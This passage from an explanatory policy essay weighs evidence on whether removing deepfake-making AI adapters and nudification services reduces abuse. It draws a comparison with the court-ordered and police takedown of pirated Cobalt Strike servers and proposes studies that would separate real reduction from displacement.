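The same study gives some reason to think access matters. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image (about 0.4%) received a response. The software that labelled the posts made mistakes, particularly when classifying a post's purpose, so the true share may be higher. Still, people who could not make a deepfake themselves rarely got one by asking in these threads. Some learned to make them from other users, and others could turn to commercial apps, where money again had an influence. In October 2025 one app changed its terms so that it could cancel the credits users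 earned by recruiting others. Promotion of the app on Reddit then fell sharply, although some promoters moved to competitors.

National totals also do not show whether the ban worked. Kamachee and colleagues report that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, found about 265 times as many realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. Video generators improved greatly in that period, so abuse could have risen this much even if the ban had worked. The figures also exclude adult victims and any videos the charity did not find.

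### What worked against pirated Cobalt Strike

Computer security offers a more encouraging example. Companies test their defences by simulating attacks with Cobalt Strike, a commercial program. Its maker, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals have long used pirated copies to control computers they have broken into, including in ransomware attacks on hospitals.

In spring 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security warnings, obtained an American court order against the people using these copies. The order, based partly on copyright infringement, allowed them to disrupt the servers involved. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an international police operation, supported by Europol, the EU's police agency. The police reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers had taken down 593 of them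 by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

Fortra had an interest in reporting success and could count only the copies it detected. Criminals could also switch to similar programs, such as the free tool Sliver, so the 80% figure does not show that attacks fell. But it is good evidence that a determined developer can make one popular tool much harder to misuse, even after pirates have copied it. Open AI training tools lack most of the features that made this possible.

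| | Pirated Cobalt Strike | Open AI training tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to use it | Only paying customers have it | The maker gives it to everyone |
| Signs of misuse | Attackers' servers are visible on the internet | A home computer can run it offline |
| Who can interrupt misuse | Internet and server companies | Often nobody, once the user has the file |
| Maker's incentive to act | Piracy harms its sales and reputation | Often weak, especially for volunteers |

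Commercial nudification websites resemble pirated Cobalt Strike more than adapters do. They need servers, internet addresses and usually payments, so investigators can find them and ask other companies to stop serving them. Spaces are even easier to find and shut down because the host already runs them.

### How to tell reduction from displacement

If police records of offenders' tools also gave the date and source of each download, researchers could see whether offenders found substitutes after a host banned a tool, and how quickly. Researchers would need records from several countries, because hosts and their users are in many countries.

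Researchers could run another test using the list of models that Civitai deleted. Volunteers re-uploaded adapters depicting some people to Hugging Face, but apparently not those depicting others. Working with victim-support groups, researchers could compare how many new deepfakes of each person appeared in the following months. They would have to match people who were equally popular targets before the ban, since volunteers were more likely to save the adapters in greatest demand.

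Hugging Face could run a better experiment without leaving any abusive model online longer than necessary. If it had a backlog of several thousand adapters, its moderators could review them in random order. Researchers would then search every site they could for new deepfakes of two groups: people whose adapters were removed in the first weeks and people whose adapters were still awaiting review. If the two groups had similar numbers, abusers were probably finding other copies of the removed adapters. If the first group had clearly fewer, researchers would also need to check whether abusers had chosen different victims.
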